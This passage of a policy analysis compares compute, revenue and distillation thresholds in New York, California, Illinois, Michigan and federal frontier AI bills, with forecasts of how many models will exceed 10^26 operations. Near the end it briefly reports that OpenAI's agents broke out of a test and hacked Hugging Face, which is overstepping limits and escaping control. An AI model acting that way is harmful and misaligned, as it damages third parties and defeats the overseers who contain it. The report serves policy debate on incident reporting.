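Neither federal proposal has a general distillation rule like New York's in 2025. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in its provision for emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings.

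This wording is broader than New York's because it has no $5 million minimum and does not require the new model to be smaller than the old one or to match its abilities. But it applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order, so it does not cover any copy that already exists.

An order also binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would probably not bind a rival that had independently copied the model's answers. The secretary could issue a separate order against the rival only if the rival was itself a frontier developer, and a company that trains only small distilled models would not be one.

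### What would happen to the state thresholds?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The June 2026 draft was narrower and would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The forum expected the New York, California and Illinois frontier laws to be among those most affected.

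Parts of those laws might still have been enforceable. The draft let states regulate what happens "upon or after" a model's deployment, so New York could have argued that it could still require transparency reports, which are due at release. Its 10^26 threshold would then still have determined who had to publish them. The requirements for safety frameworks and reports on internal use would have been harder to defend, and the $500 million threshold mostly determines who has to produce those.

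The FRONTIER Act instead lists the subjects its ban covers: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. These include most of the duties that depend on the state thresholds. The ban has no end date and applies to laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A state might argue that its existing duties are not new, but that argument is weak because the bill bars states from *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

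The ban would protect every company that builds an AI model, including those below the federal thresholds. If the under secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have no duties under the federal law. New York could not use its own lower threshold to require a safety framework or incident reports from that developer. States also could not extend those duties to distilled models that the federal law leaves out.

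Some state rules would probably survive. Illinois protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and whistleblowing is not on the bill's list, so the 10^26 threshold would still apply there. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal law, using the federal tiers.

Illinois's act lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* points out that, unlike California and New York, Illinois will accept a standard only if it also requires audits at least as strict as its own. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits, but of a different group of companies. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in AI spending over three years needs an audit in Illinois but would not need one under the federal bill.

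By late August, PRIA had recorded no roll-call votes on the FRONTIER Act. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must have filed disclosure statements in both states by then.

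## Who would be covered under each version, and who would be missed?

Leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have duties under both versions of New York's RAISE Act and under Michigan's HB 4668, and they could claim the legal protection in Illinois's SB 3444. The four texts differ in how they treat almost every other developer. New York's 2026 law places few duties on a rich laboratory with no sales, and none on a company whose models all used 10^26 operations or fewer. A company below that threshold is no longer necessarily far behind the leading laboratories. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 operations.

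### Six kinds of developer

In the Illinois column, meeting the test for coverage can benefit a developer, because one that publishes the required safety documents is protected from some lawsuits. The column for New York's 2026 law also shows roughly who is covered under California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which use the same thresholds.

| Developer | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois SB 3444 |
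|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Covered | Covered, upper tier | Covered | Can claim protection |
| Startup with no revenue and one run of 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered, lower tier | Covered, but only for about a year | Can claim protection |
| Firm whose run just above 10^26 operations costs $80 million | Not covered | Covered; tier depends on revenue | Probably covered, if experiments count | Can claim protection |
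| Foreign developer of open models, all below 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it uses $100 million of computing in 12 months | Protection only for a model costing over $100 million |
| Firm that only distills | Covered once it spends over $100 million on models costing over $5 million each | Not covered | Covered if it uses $100 million of computing in 12 months | Protection only for a model that passes a threshold itself |
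| University | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research | Covered only if it uses $100 million of computing in 12 months | Protection only for a model that passes a threshold |

**The startup with no revenue** would need roughly $190 million to $590 million of compute for its run at late 2026 prices, so it meets every compute-cost threshold in the table. Only its lack of revenue keeps it in the lower tier of the 2026 law. Under its 12-month limit, Michigan's bill would stop covering the startup about a year after it stopped training. A company with nothing to sell has little reason to publish how many operations its training used, so outsiders may not know which companies fit this description.

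**An $80 million training run** would cost slightly less than the lowest estimate for late 2026, $96 million, but a firm could reach that price with NVIDIA's new Rubin chip at a hypothetical $20 an hour. Under the 2025 bill, the firm could have trained ten such models for $800 million and still had no duties, because none of them was a frontier model and the aggregate test counted only spending on frontier models. Michigan's bill would probably cover the firm after the first model, because the experiments behind that run would likely bring its total spending above $100 million.

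Michigan's bill is the only one of the four that could easily impose duties on a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai would probably meet its test for coverage if all their research computing counted, although Michigan would have trouble enforcing the bill against them.

Z.ai's open model GLM 5.3 is a plausible but unproven case of a dangerous model below the threshold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security patches that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI estimates that two earlier GLM models used 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but GLM 5.3 may have used more.

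The Future of Privacy Forum lists New York's exemption for university research as a difference from California's law. The exemption rarely matters in practice, because a university running 1,000 H100 chips day and night at 40 percent utilization would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

### Which models have passed 10^26?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI rates the Grok-3 estimate as high-precision. It calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and says the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have exceeded 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI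 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

xAI merged with the social network X in 2025. New York counts the revenue of affiliates, so xAI is very likely in the upper tier however little Grok itself earns.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's GPT-4.5 crosses the compute threshold. Epoch AI's list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 operations, a low-precision figure apparently derived from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI also estimates that training used at least 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization but only 7.7 × 10^25 at 25 percent. The same hardware estimate puts the compute cost above $100 million. If the operation count on Epoch AI's list is right, GPT-4.5 falls outside both New York definitions but inside the Illinois one, which requires a model to meet only the compute threshold or the cost threshold.

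The disclosure about Claude is more important because it comes from the developer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic said many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. The thread cites Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that some of these models "pushed the frontier of capabilities". A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus did not.

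New York's law still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without a legal duty to publish anything about it, although in practice it publishes system cards.

Each of the other texts treats such a model differently. Michigan's bill would have covered it, because the bill's duties apply to a large developer's foundation models in general. The 2025 New York bill would have covered it only if Anthropic had distilled it from a larger qualifying model for more than $5 million. Nesov speculates that one Opus version was made partly this way. Under SB 3444, Anthropic could claim protection for the model only if the model's compute cost exceeded $100 million.

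### How many will pass it?

Two forecasts from 2025 predicted fast growth in the number of models above 10^26 operations.

| Forecast | Date | Estimated models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2026 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

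Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip performance and run length, and assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they have been since 2010. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the total compute that will be available for AI and divides the share used for training among models of different sizes. It gives a 90 percent interval and warns that its middle estimates are probably too low because its database includes only notable models.

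Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to expect fewer. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep making their training runs larger, but Anthropic, a leading developer, spent much of 2026 improving its models without crossing 10^26. Other developers may have scaled up as expected.

The forecasts count models rather than the developers that the laws regulate, and thirty models could easily come from ten companies. DIGIT, New York's AI office, could therefore have far fewer companies to oversee than the table suggests. It could also have more reports to read, because New York requires a new one for each substantially modified version of a model, while Epoch AI counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

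Epoch AI concludes that any regulator that sets a threshold at a fixed number of operations must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

### Do operations or dollars measure danger?

The main criticism of all these tests is that neither the operation count nor the training cost measures what a model can do. The evidence is mixed, because the operation count gives some indication of ability among models of a similar age.

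Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for models whose real operation count it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In the worst case it lists, DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model trained with 4.6 times as many operations. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.2 × 10^25 operations would perform like an ordinary one trained with 10^26. The operation count is therefore useful for separating the largest models from small ones, but it is much too rough to show that a model at 1.1 × 10^26 is more dangerous than one at 9 × 10^25.

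More training operations also do not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that it lacked improvements in training methods that other labs had made.

Nesov guesses that more efficient training methods in 2026 let developers reach the same ability with about a third of the operations. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that took 3 × 10^26. The new model would not be covered, because the law requires *more* than 10^26. Nesov's guess is informed, but nobody outside the laboratories can check it.

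The gains may not help all developers equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) notes that many improvements work better in larger runs. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a method saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but cuts the requirement fourfold at 10^25. Very small developers would then gain less than the headline figures suggest. This offers New York little reassurance, because the developers most likely to come close to the threshold already train at the scale where such methods work.

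None of the four texts counts the computing spent when a model runs. A model with 100 billion weights uses roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^14 operations and one with a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but the model's legal status is the same. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1, because their extra computing at run time changes the usual relationship between scores and training compute.

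OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and running its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. This is evidence of how much computing the thresholds ignore, but weak evidence of how much danger that computing adds, because much of the computing used to run the models presumably went to ordinary customer requests.

A dollar threshold has all of these problems because it is based on the cost of the same training operations. It also changes with the price of renting chips, which has no effect on what the finished model can do.

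### California's experts: a first filter

Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The report advises that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", and that if lawmakers use them, they may work best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

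According to the report, the operation count is useful because it is measurable, it is available before training starts, and the companies that run data centers can check it. But different kinds of model need very different amounts of computing, better methods can quickly make a threshold out of date, and the count doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Distillation, synthetic data and computing at run time complicate the measure further.

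Bommasani and colleagues treat training compute and monetary cost as two measures of the resources that go into a model. They prefer compute because monetary cost is hard to compare between developers. This is a direct argument against the dollar threshold in New York's 2025 definition, though it came too late to affect the vote.

The report also raises concerns about thresholds based on general facts about a company, such as its size. A small developer like DeepSeek can build an influential model, and a large firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. Three months later, California adopted a $500 million revenue test and combined it with a threshold of 10^26 operations. This excludes the large firm, which never passes 10^26, but still misses the small developer, whose revenue is too low. The report accepts that a revenue threshold may suit a law meant to protect startups, so California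 followed some of its advice but not all of it.

A first filter can safely include harmless models, because they will be examined later, but only a second check can catch a dangerous model that the filter excludes. New York's 2026 law has no second check for models below its threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a lower default threshold, 10^25 operations, and lets regulators also consider benchmark results or the number of users for models below it. A scientific panel can alert regulators to a risky model that these measures miss.

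### A test for who must report

Defenders can reply that the thresholds only decide who has to report to the state and the public, and that the reports are meant to reveal what is dangerous. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

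This is a good answer to the complaint that 10^26 operations is an arbitrary measure of danger, because a reporting law mainly needs to cover the companies that know most about advanced models, and these laws do. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about missed developers, since the state will not receive evidence from a company with no duty to provide it.

A law can also cover a company without requiring it to report a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 is meant for companies like OpenAI, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Changing the operation count or the revenue test would not have closed this gap, because it was in the rules on what to report. OpenAI,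 which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### What the alternatives would cost

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring danger, but a developer can run them only after building the model. Experts would also have to agree on which tests to trust, and Bommasani and colleagues still considered that an open question in 2025.

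Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, is a possible compromise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to help set common limits on their own progress. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss would be difficult to use in a statute partly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

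The number of users shows how many people a failure could affect. But nobody knows that number until after release, and the developer of an open model may never know it. A developer that uses its most powerful model only internally would have no users to count.

**Company spending**, as in Congress's FRONTIER Act, is a better guide to a developer's resources than the price of one run, but a threshold based on it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If smaller companies' budgets had grown at anything like that rate, many of them would easily have passed a threshold that only the leading companies met in 2023.

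The operation count looks better when compared with these alternatives than when judged alone. But it depends on developers' honesty, because they decide for themselves whether they have exceeded the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warn that companies may conclude that a law does not apply to them. Capability tests that outsiders can repeat would rely less on that honesty.

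### Should the number go up or down?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53 so that they still apply to models and developers at the frontier. It must favor simple definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations. If hundreds of models pass it by 2030, as Epoch AI expects, most will be well behind the best, and a higher threshold would spare their developers some unnecessary work. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. But if leading laboratories can already advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26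 operations, the threshold is too high today.

Open models make a higher threshold riskier. They have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An ability that first appears in a model above the threshold may therefore soon be available in one that anyone can download, from a developer that no state regulates.

If California's legislature changed the threshold on the department's advice and New York's did not, companies would again have to work out separately whether each state's law covers them.
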